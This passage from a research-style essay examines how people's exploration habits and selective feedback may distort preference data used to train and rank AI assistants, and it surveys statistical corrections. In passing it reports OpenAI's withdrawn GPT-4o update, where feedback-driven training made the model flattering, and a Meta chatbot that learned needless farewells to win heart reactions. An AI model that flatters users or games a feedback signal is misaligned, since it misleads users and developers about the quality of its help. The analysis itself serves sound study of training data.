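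Logs may also begin too late to show people's exploration. Hicke and Tomlinson treated people as new to Copilot if they had not used it in at least three months, but some had probably spent a year with ChatGPT first. If the newsletter writer compared five assistants last year and now opens only one, then in the log kept by that assistant's company, the writer would appear to have chosen its product on the first day and never tried anything else.

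## Which training and evaluation data are most exposed?

When a log begins too late to show what the newsletter writer tried, a developer can give her answers from several assistants to compare. The developer then decides what she tries. How far exploration habits can distort preference data depends largely on who makes that decision. It also depends on how many more choices people expect to make and on who leaves or gives no feedback.

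The last column of this table is inferred from the laboratory findings and from how developers collect each kind of data. No study appears to have compared all five kinds using the same people.

| Kind of data | Who decides what people try | Choices still to come | Whose views are missing | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned comparisons | The developer | Matter little, since people see both answers | Annotators who quit or fail checks | Low |
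| Public voting sites | The site picks the models, voters pick the requests | Matter little while names are hidden | Visitors who don't vote or don't return | Low for models, higher for requests and voters |
| Thumbs and other reactions | Mostly the user | Often many | Silent users and people who left | High |
| Retention | The user | Often many | People who never tried the product | High |
| Personal profiles | The user, then increasingly the system | Often many | The user's own views on what she hasn't tried | Highest |

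### Assigned comparisons

Annotators have little reason to explore because they see both answers before judging. If the developer fixed the pairs in advance, rejecting a model's answer doesn't make that model less likely to appear again, so the hot stove effect has little influence on which model wins.

Narrow habits can still affect which requests annotators see, because developers take some requests from real traffic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, used such requests to train a version of Meta's chatbot. If users have stopped asking an assistant to summarise long reports because it once failed at that, a sample of its traffic will contain few such requests. Annotators' judgements of the answers may be sound, but they will cover only what users still ask for.

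Annotators' beliefs about what a system can do can also affect their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare 15 pairs of simulated driving videos to help improve a self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one video in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

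People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the other. Neither group differed clearly from people who had watched no video.

This suggests that an early bad experience can affect how someone judges a system's later behaviour, even when they don't choose what they see. But one video just before the task is a poor substitute for months of selective use. The final analysis also covered only 46 people per group, out of 259 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

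In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues showed that an annotator's wrong beliefs about an agent can affect its training. An agent that moved without errors scored 7.9 when the simulated annotator knew this, but 3.5 when the annotator expected half of the agent's moves to be random.

Annotators may also have no settled preference to report. The April 2026 paper that found inconsistent ratings in PRISM also examined 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests were. Among pairs of ratings for the same request worded differently, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

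Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent people rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority judgement on 18.6% of requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction. But if most of the requests were harmful, careless ratings would usually be lower than careful ones even if the raters weren't lenient. The researchers leave open whether removing the most inconsistent people's ratings from a reward model's training data would improve the model.

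If inconsistent annotators are still learning what they like, their ratings should become more consistent as they gain experience. If they make up a preference each time from whatever comes to mind, experience may make little difference. It's impossible to tell which is happening from the harm ratings, because the dataset doesn't show how people's judgements developed.

### What random pairing does on a voting site

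Arena still chooses the two anonymous models itself, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, lists the rules for choosing them. Publicly available models are usually equally likely to appear, but Arena can show new or leading models more often. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available.

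An earlier version of the policy, from when the site was called LMArena, made models more likely to appear if their scores were high or uncertain. This was adaptive sampling, because earlier votes partly determined which models later voters saw. Showing leading models more often has the same effect. Arena reweights votes to correct for models' unequal chances of appearing, which it can do because it sets those chances. This correction is much harder for a developer studying ordinary use, who doesn't know how likely a subscriber is to open a particular assistant.

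Random pairing stops a voter's past experience from determining which models she judges. If a model disappoints her, she can't avoid it in later battles. She also can't learn more about an unfamiliar model by voting for it, since the site reveals both names whichever answer she picks.

However, the site randomly picks the models only after the user has decided what to ask. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on short requests and 40% of votes on long ones. If 80% of requests are short, A wins 56% of votes overall. If half were short, A would win 50%. More random pairs would make either figure more precise, but they wouldn't show which mix of requests is right.

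About 26% of requests from April to July 2025 involved coding and 12% involved creative writing, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The newsletter writer would learn more from the creative-writing results than from the overall ranking. Even those results would leave out tasks people had given up asking AI to do.

About 70% of those votes were the first in their session. In later rounds, the site gave the previous winning answer to both new models as context, so a voter might favour the answer she wanted to build on. Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but less so when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

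In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of direct chats, where users pick a model themselves, into blind battles. It has counted these votes since May, which makes people's own choices of model matter more. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term to its formula to remove this advantage. The new votes also include more long, difficult and coding requests, which that term doesn't correct for.

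### Who votes, and how their standards change

Voting is voluntary, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes, and a small group casts many of the votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Voters whose votes spanned at least a month made up 6% of voters but cast 29% of votes. If these voters chose one model over another 60% of the time and everyone else split evenly, that model would win 52.9% of the votes. Giving each voter equal weight would reduce this to 50.6%, which could change the order of two close models.

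The analysis covered only models whose versions stayed fixed, so it could show whether voters changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and by 1.9 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from the start, so experience on Arena can't be the whole explanation.

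Chen and colleagues argue that people's standards rose as AI improved. Voters may have come to expect more, or become better at noticing flaws. This rise remained after the researchers controlled for the recorded features of requests, though they couldn't read the requests themselves. They identified voters by network address, so they may have counted several people as one voter.

Choices between the two answers were steadier. Among votes for one answer over the other, the share won by the stronger model showed no trend in 2024, though it had fallen during 2023, when the data covered fewer votes and models. A developer can therefore compare rankings across 2024 more safely than they can compare the share of answers people found acceptable.

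Harsher standards could still shrink the gaps in a ranking that counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and a rise in "both are bad" votes reduces decisive votes from 65% to 51% of the total. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's lead on the Bradley–Terry scale falls from 0.44 to 0.34, so the preference for it looks weaker even though the order stays the same.

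Any bias in the votes can also carry over into automated evaluation. In July 2026, Arena introduced rankings by reward models based on its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*.

### Hearts, thumbs and the withdrawn update

Feedback inside a product comes from people who chose to use it and then chose to react. On Meta's chatbot, users gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. People often used them to end a conversation warmly.

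Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. They labelled every answer without a heart as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or never used hearts. The model therefore learned partly when people react, not just which answers they like.

When the researchers trained a chatbot to score higher on this reward model, users gave it 28% more hearts in a live trial. But strong training on this signal could also produce needless farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had apparently learned to associate farewells with approval, since people often gave hearts at the end of friendly conversations.

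These hearts came only from people already using the chatbot, and they didn't show whether those people would have liked another assistant better. A trial that randomly assigns users to versions can show which version current users react to more, but not how people who left before the trial would have reacted.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how such feedback can affect both training and a release decision. On 2 May 2025, about a week after the update reached users, OpenAI said it believed the update's changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, had together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

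The case doesn't show that exploration habits caused the problem. OpenAI didn't say which other assistants these users had tried, how long they had used ChatGPT, or whether more experienced users reacted differently. OpenAI decided who got the new version in the trial, so the favourable results didn't come only from people who had sought it out. People may simply enjoy agreeable answers when they read them, however much they have explored.

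Exploration could have made the problem worse if users who disliked flattery had already left or stopped giving feedback, but the account contains no evidence of this. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could reduce the influence of momentary pleasure, but more of the data would come from people who stay, unless OpenAI also followed up with those who leave.

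### Counting who comes back

Retention is the share of people who return to a product after a given time. Unlike a survey of current users, it counts people who leave, but it doesn't show why they left.

Suppose newcomers give up on an assistant if its first two drafts both fail. One assistant succeeds on each draft with an independent 60% chance, so 16% of newcomers leave (0.4 × 0.4), all because of bad luck. Another always succeeds for 60% of people and always fails for the other 40%, who are right to leave because it doesn't suit their work. Retention figures would correctly show that more people leave the second assistant, but they wouldn't show that everyone who left the first had misjudged it.

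People can also return out of habit, like some participants in the Bing experiment who had forgotten to switch back. Retention therefore reflects a mix of satisfaction, early luck and the effort of switching.

Using reactions as a substitute for retention doesn't separate these influences. In Meta's data, users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up reactions, the odds were 5% higher. The researchers adjusted for first-day chatbot use, but people who already liked the chatbot could still have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

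### Profiles and the feedback loop

A personal profile records one user's tastes or circumstances so that a system can adapt its answers to them. Because a profile covers only one person, her bad luck can't be offset by other people's luck, as it can in pooled data. The newsletter writer used assistant A 19 times and B once, so a profile could record a strong preference for A that she never had. A service that chooses between assistants for her might then stop offering B.

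A feedback loop forms if the system learns from narrow choices, offers less variety, and then records even narrower choices. Suppose a user likes terse and chatty drafts equally, but by chance 60% of the drafts she has kept are terse. If the system offers the two styles in those proportions and she picks at random from what it offers, her share of terse drafts stays at about 60% on average. If the system instead squares the odds in favour of the leading style each time it updates her profile, the share of terse drafts rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, 96% and 99.8%, although her taste never changes.

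The loop can therefore narrow her choices even without exploration habits, as long as the system exaggerates small differences. Those habits could start the loop by giving the first style an undeserved lead, and could make it harder to escape. If she also avoids unfamiliar styles, occasional chatty drafts may not be enough to correct the profile.

In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated a similar loop, in which recommender systems learned from choices their own recommendations had influenced. The simulated users' choices became more alike without becoming more valuable to them. In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported a field experiment at Spotify in which people who received personalised podcast recommendations listened to more podcasts. Each person's selection became less varied, although variety across all listeners increased. The experiment is evidence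 that recommendations narrow individual choices, but it didn't test whether repeated training on those choices narrows them further.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates how language models and authors influence each other's wording. Simulated authors stayed more different from one another when each model learned more from its own author. This suggests personalisation can preserve variety across a population, but it doesn't show whether each person keeps exploring.

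Evidence from real AI use is less direct. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the ideas in WildChat users' messages became less diverse after new GPT versions came out, and stayed less diverse. The paper interprets this as evidence of a loop in which models learn people's beliefs and then reinforce them. The timing is consistent with such a loop, but a new release can also change who uses a service and what they use it for. Proving the loop would require showing that earlier users' narrower messages changed the model, and that the changed model then narrowed later messages.

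### Has anyone traced the bias into a trained model?

No published study appears to have traced exploration bias from people's choices through training to a model's behaviour. Researchers have traced other biases part of the way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) linked surface features of answers in training data to the preferences of reward models. The models' preferences differed from those of the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations. The features correlated at 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

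Meta's needless farewells come closer to showing the full route from a habit in people's feedback to something a trained chatbot wrote. But that habit was about when people gave hearts, not which assistants or answers they had tried. Researchers could test exploration bias by randomly giving people broad or narrow experience of assistants and answers, then training otherwise identical models on each group's choices.

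## How can the distortion be measured and corrected?

A developer can check whether exploration habits are distorting its data without training a model. For a small share of tasks, it can open a randomly chosen assistant, ask for a rating each time, and compare the average with ratings from tasks where people chose for themselves. In Denrell's main example, selective trying lowered people's average ratings by 0.14 points when individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1. With random ratings from 400 people, a developer would detect a gap of that size about 80% of the time, if it already knew the ordinary average precisely. The two sets of tasks would have to be similar, because people also choose assistants for good reasons, such as using one for headlines and another for research.

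### Assigning what people try

Random trials stop the hot stove effect because a poor draft no longer makes the next trial less likely. In Liu and colleagues' comics experiment, participants randomly assigned to choose each series themselves rated the strips 6.4 out of 9 on average, barely more than the 6.3 from people who cycled through all five series. People who read one series at a time averaged only 6.0, so a developer should randomise the order of trials as well as the options.

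Some users in a random trial will get a worse assistant than they would have picked, and a few may leave because of it. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that randomly assigned ratings are costly to collect, so there are few of them. These ratings also record first impressions. If the newsletter writer gets one draft from an assistant she has never used, her rating is free of the hot stove effect but is still not an informed preference.

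A practice period deals with this by having each person use every option several times before the developer counts any choices, much like the forced plays in the Horizon Task. In one version of their simulations, Chan and colleagues had the system decide in each round whether to pick an option itself or let the user pick. A system trained to help learners first tried the options about equally, then let the user pick, and finally kept to the option that seemed best based on the user's picks. A system trained to help noisy experts skipped the initial trials.

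Practice takes a long time to reveal small differences between assistants. If their success rates are 60% and 70%, the worse one still gets more successes 24% of the time after ten trials of each, the same as after three, although ties become rarer. After 100 trials of each, this falls to about 6%. Trying each of three assistants on ten issues would take the newsletter writer more than half a year. She could have all three draft the same issue, but she would then have to read three drafts every week. A practice period short enough for people to tolerate can therefore correct only large misjudgements.

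### Instructions to raters

If people explore more when they expect to make more choices later, a developer could tell raters that they are picking an assistant for a single task. Their answers should then reflect less exploration, though they could still reflect ambiguity aversion, which also appears in single bets. The adapted Horizon Task suggested earlier would measure how much difference the instruction makes.

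*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found in a simulated driving task that instructions can change how people express their preferences. People compared short stretches of a vehicle's route across a grid, and could judge each stretch by what the vehicle had gained or by how good its decisions had been. People trained to use one of these standards gave answers that closely matched it. Rewording the question without training worked only in some cases. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on one task had to apply the standard to another. For one of the standards, the training had no effect, possibly because it had tired them.

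This kind of training makes raters' answers easier to interpret, but it can't teach them how good an unfamiliar assistant is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are changing how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

### Rating again after the outcome

People can also rate an answer again once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people in an imaginary online shop. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop hid the products' features, so shoppers had to ask a chatbot about them. They then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

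The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given right after a conversation and another on ratings given after the outcome. Between the immediate and later ratings, the first chatbot's average fell from 3.74 to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. Immediate ratings alone would have put the worse chatbot slightly ahead.

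This study involved real people, but its training data came from a language model that played the shoppers and raters and simulated the outcomes. Simulating outcomes takes much less time than waiting for real ones, but it depends on the model predicting them reasonably well.

A second rating corrects what someone believes about the option she used but adds no information about the options she passed over, so it can't replace random trials. It is also harder to collect outside an experiment. The browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues obtained second ratings for only 39% of the conversations it recorded and missed conversations on phones. It also had to monitor people's browsing and email, although the researchers kept browsing histories on participants' own computers and asked permission before collecting any part of them.

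### Recording what people could have chosen

Most preference data come from ordinary use, where a developer can't assign every trial but can still record the alternatives. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes logs with four entries for each event: the situation, the option the system picked, the result, and the probability that the system would pick that option in that situation.

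For an AI product, the recorded situation should include the kind of task, the assistants on the menu, the default, and how often the person had used each assistant. The developer should also record the exact model version. Keeping this log takes little effort, but a developer who doesn't save the probabilities at the time may be unable to reconstruct them later. If the product always opens the same assistant in the same situation, every probability is 0 or 1, and the log is of little use for correcting the distortion.

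### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting uses these probabilities to make up for the trials that didn't happen. If the system had a probability e of picking an option, the analyst counts the result 1/e times. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) gives the estimate for an option as

estimate = (1/T) × sum of (result/e) over the occasions when the system picked it

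where T is the total number of occasions, including those when the system picked something else.

Suppose 1,000 writers each try assistant B once. It produces a usable draft 80% of the time for half of them and 40% of the time for the other half, so its true average is 60%. On average, 600 writers get a usable first draft. The service gives B again to each of these writers with 90% probability and to each of the other 400 with 10% probability.

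| First draft | Writers | Got B again | Usable second drafts | Each counts as | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 600 | 540 | 360 | 1/0.9 | 400 |
| Not usable | 400 | 40 | 20 | 1/0.1 | 200 |

Of the 580 second drafts, 380 are usable, or 66%. This is too high because B suits most of the writers who got it again. Averaging each writer's results first gives 52%, which is too low because of the hot stove effect. The weighted total is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, which is the correct rate.

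Weighting can let a few people dominate the result. Each of the 40 writers in the second row represents ten. If the service had given B to only 1% of the disappointed writers, about four people would have represented 400, and one usable draft would have moved the estimate by ten percentage points. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, weighting removed the bias but made the mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the uncorrected averages.

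Analysts can reduce this error by predicting a result for every writer and using the weights only to correct the predictions. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) also adjust how much each term counts, to limit its contribution to the overall error.

Weighting fails if the service never gives B to writers after a bad first draft. The second row of the table is then empty, and the estimate falls to 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the shortfall equals what the untried cases would have contributed, which is 200 usable drafts in this example. Dividing by 600 instead of 1,000 gives 67%, but that describes only the writers who started well. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct either estimate, because B would still never be tried after a bad first draft.

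Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that a system with such gaps could avoid options it has never tried in a given situation, estimate their results from similar cases, or limit how often it relies on them. The last worked particularly well in their tests. All three help a system make safer decisions with the data it has, but none shows what the disappointed writers would have thought of B, and avoiding B would make the hot stove effect permanent.

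When people choose for themselves, no one knows the probability of each choice, so analysts have to estimate it from recorded behaviour. The estimates will be wrong if an important cause is missing from the log, such as a friend's bad experience with B. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding* describes methods that correct these estimates using a small set of ratings of randomly assigned options. A developer could collect a few of these more expensive ratings and use them to improve a much larger set of ordinary ones.

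Weighting can also correct model rankings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies voting sites that use earlier votes to decide which models to show. If the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit people's choices exactly, showing some pairs more often can change the ranking, even with unlimited votes and unchanged preferences. The paper's method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was shown. It also adds an AI judge's predictions and uses human votes to correct the judge's bias.

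This method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in tests on synthetic data. But unless the AI judge is perfect, the site has to keep showing some random pairs. The method also assumes that each new request is independent of earlier ones, so it can't correct for tasks that people have given up asking AI to do.

### Other corrections for adaptive data

Nie and colleagues tested two other corrections for data gathered by algorithms. In sample splitting, the algorithm takes two results each time it picks an option. It uses one to decide what to try next and saves the other for the final average. Early luck in the results used for choosing can't affect the saved results, so the average is unbiased, but the analyst throws away half the data. In tests with 8 to 40 results, the mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than without the correction.

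The other correction, conditional likelihood, finds the set of true averages that makes the recorded results most likely, given which options the algorithm went on to pick. In the same tests, it left between 2% and 18% of the original bias and reduced the mean squared error in every case, sometimes by more than half. To use it, the analyst has to know the algorithm's rule and add random noise to its decisions while it collects data.

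Neither sample splitting nor conditional likelihood can repair an existing log. To adapt sample splitting to people, a developer could save a second draft from the assistant the writer picked and ask someone with similar tastes to rate it. The writer wouldn't see this draft, so it couldn't affect her next choice. Conditional likelihood would be harder to adapt, because no one knows exactly how she decides which assistant to pick.

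### Modelling how people explore

An analyst can instead include exploration in the model of choice. A simple version adds two terms to the standard formula:

log-odds of picking A over B = b(vA − vB) + c(uA − uB) + h

Here uA and uB measure how uncertain the person is about each assistant, perhaps estimated from how often she has used it. The number c is positive if she seeks out unfamiliar options and negative if she avoids them, and h measures how strongly she tends to repeat her last choice. After fitting the model, the developer keeps the values v as its estimate of what she likes and discards the rest.

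Several combinations of v and c may fit the same choices, as in the earlier example of a better assistant with a penalty for being unfamiliar. Randomly assigning groups of people to try each assistant a different number of times would help, since differences in taste would then be unlikely to explain differences between the groups. Even a correct model recovers only what a person currently believes about each assistant.

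A further step is to model how people learn, in order to infer what results they must have seen. Assuming the wrong learning rule can make a system's help harmful, but some rules seem to be safer guesses than others. Chan and colleagues trained a system to help users who usually pick the option with the best average so far and occasionally pick at random. It also helped the three other kinds of user who had room to improve. Over 50 rounds, those three gained between 0.3 and 1.8 successes, while users who already chose almost perfectly lost 1.1. We don't know which rule would be the safest guess for real people.

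### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own value of b instead of fixing it at 1. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the request, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. In the main experiment, b was then

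b = 1/(1 + exp(−30(0.4 − D)))

This makes b almost 1 when D is 0.2, one half when D is 0.4, and almost 0 when D is 0.6. A comparison with b close to 0 has almost no influence on training.

The researchers tested this on questions with one unbiased answer and one that reflected a known bias. They marked the biased answer as preferred in three quarters of the training comparisons. The resulting model gave the unbiased answer to 67.6% of the test questions, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training and about 2% for models trained with a fixed b. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the improvement over a fixed b was more than 80 percentage points. For four kinds that it recognised little better than chance, the improvement was at most one point.

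Horter and colleagues did not test exploration biases. The smaller of their two datasets covers eight biases, including the sunk cost fallacy and insensitivity to sample size. Those two may contribute to people settling on an option too soon, but neither is a habit of trying or avoiding options. Every item in both datasets is a single comparison, with no history of earlier trials. The biased labels were simulated, so the results don't show how well a judge would detect bias in real annotators.

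Exploration bias would be hard to detect this way because each choice can look sensible on its own. A judge would have no reason to flag the newsletter writer's nineteenth use of A without a record showing that she has tried B only once. Lowering b for all her choices would make the error worse, because the model would treat her choices as careless, and only a very large difference in value could then explain why she picked A 19 times out of 20. Lowering b to 0.5 would raise the estimate of A's lead from 2.9 to 5.9. Giving less weight to selected choices could reduce false confidence in A, but only another trial of B could show whether she would like it.

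### Prompting people to try alternatives

A product can provide that trial by occasionally suggesting another assistant. Chan and colleagues proved that this can work for a user who usually asks for the option with the best average so far. The system usually gives her the option she has requested most, but it also gives her each of the others at ever longer intervals. Because it never stops trying the others, it eventually corrects an unlucky start and chooses the best option in almost every round.

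Each user can lose little by trying alternatives. If the writer tries one for every tenth issue, she will do so five times in a year of 50 issues. If it succeeds 50% of the time instead of 60%, she loses half a usable draft a year on average. Five trials are too few to show much about her own taste, but the same number from each of 1,000 writers would give a good estimate of how well the alternative suits writers in general.

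If people can decline the suggestion, the developer should compare everyone who received one with a random group who received none, as in the Bing experiment. Commercial incentives are a bigger obstacle. A company has little reason to suggest a rival's product, so independent researchers or services that offer many models would probably have to run trials across companies.

### The paternalism objection

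Many of these remedies replace what someone chose with an estimate of what she would choose if she knew more. If the writer is content with A, a developer that decides she would really prefer B puts its own judgement above hers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is weaker for exploration habits, because someone who settles early may have correctly judged that looking further wasn't worth her time.

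People may also value choosing for themselves. In the comics experiment, 72% of participants who had picked their own series said they preferred to choose, as did 61% of those who had followed a fixed order or an algorithm. Liu and colleagues treat these answers as exploratory, and the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

Prompted trials may also change the preferences they are meant to measure. Many people who kept Bing after the paid trial said they had got used to it. So if a developer has the writer use B for ten issues and then records a preference for B, the trial itself may have created that preference.

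One reply is that her original choices were influenced too. Liu and colleagues point out that people can give feedback only on what a recommender has shown them. If the writer uses A because it came with her laptop, a developer who doesn't correct her record treats the laptop maker's decision as her preference.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks uncorrected data are neutral. It justifies adjusting a statistical estimate, for example by giving more weight to the few disappointed writers who tried B again, because the adjustment itself takes no choice away from anyone. It doesn't justify opening B when a writer has asked for A. The fact that something already influences her choices doesn't entitle the developer to add another influence without her consent. She should also be able to see which assistant she is using and switch back easily.

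Researchers could also test whether there is a single informed preference to recover. They would give people long experience of both assistants, with a random half starting on A and the other half on B, and then let everyone choose. If about the same share of each half picked A, the order would have made little difference overall. If 70% of those who started with A picked it, but only 30% of those who started with B did, the order would have decided the choice of at least 40% of people, and no correction could recover a single informed preference for them.
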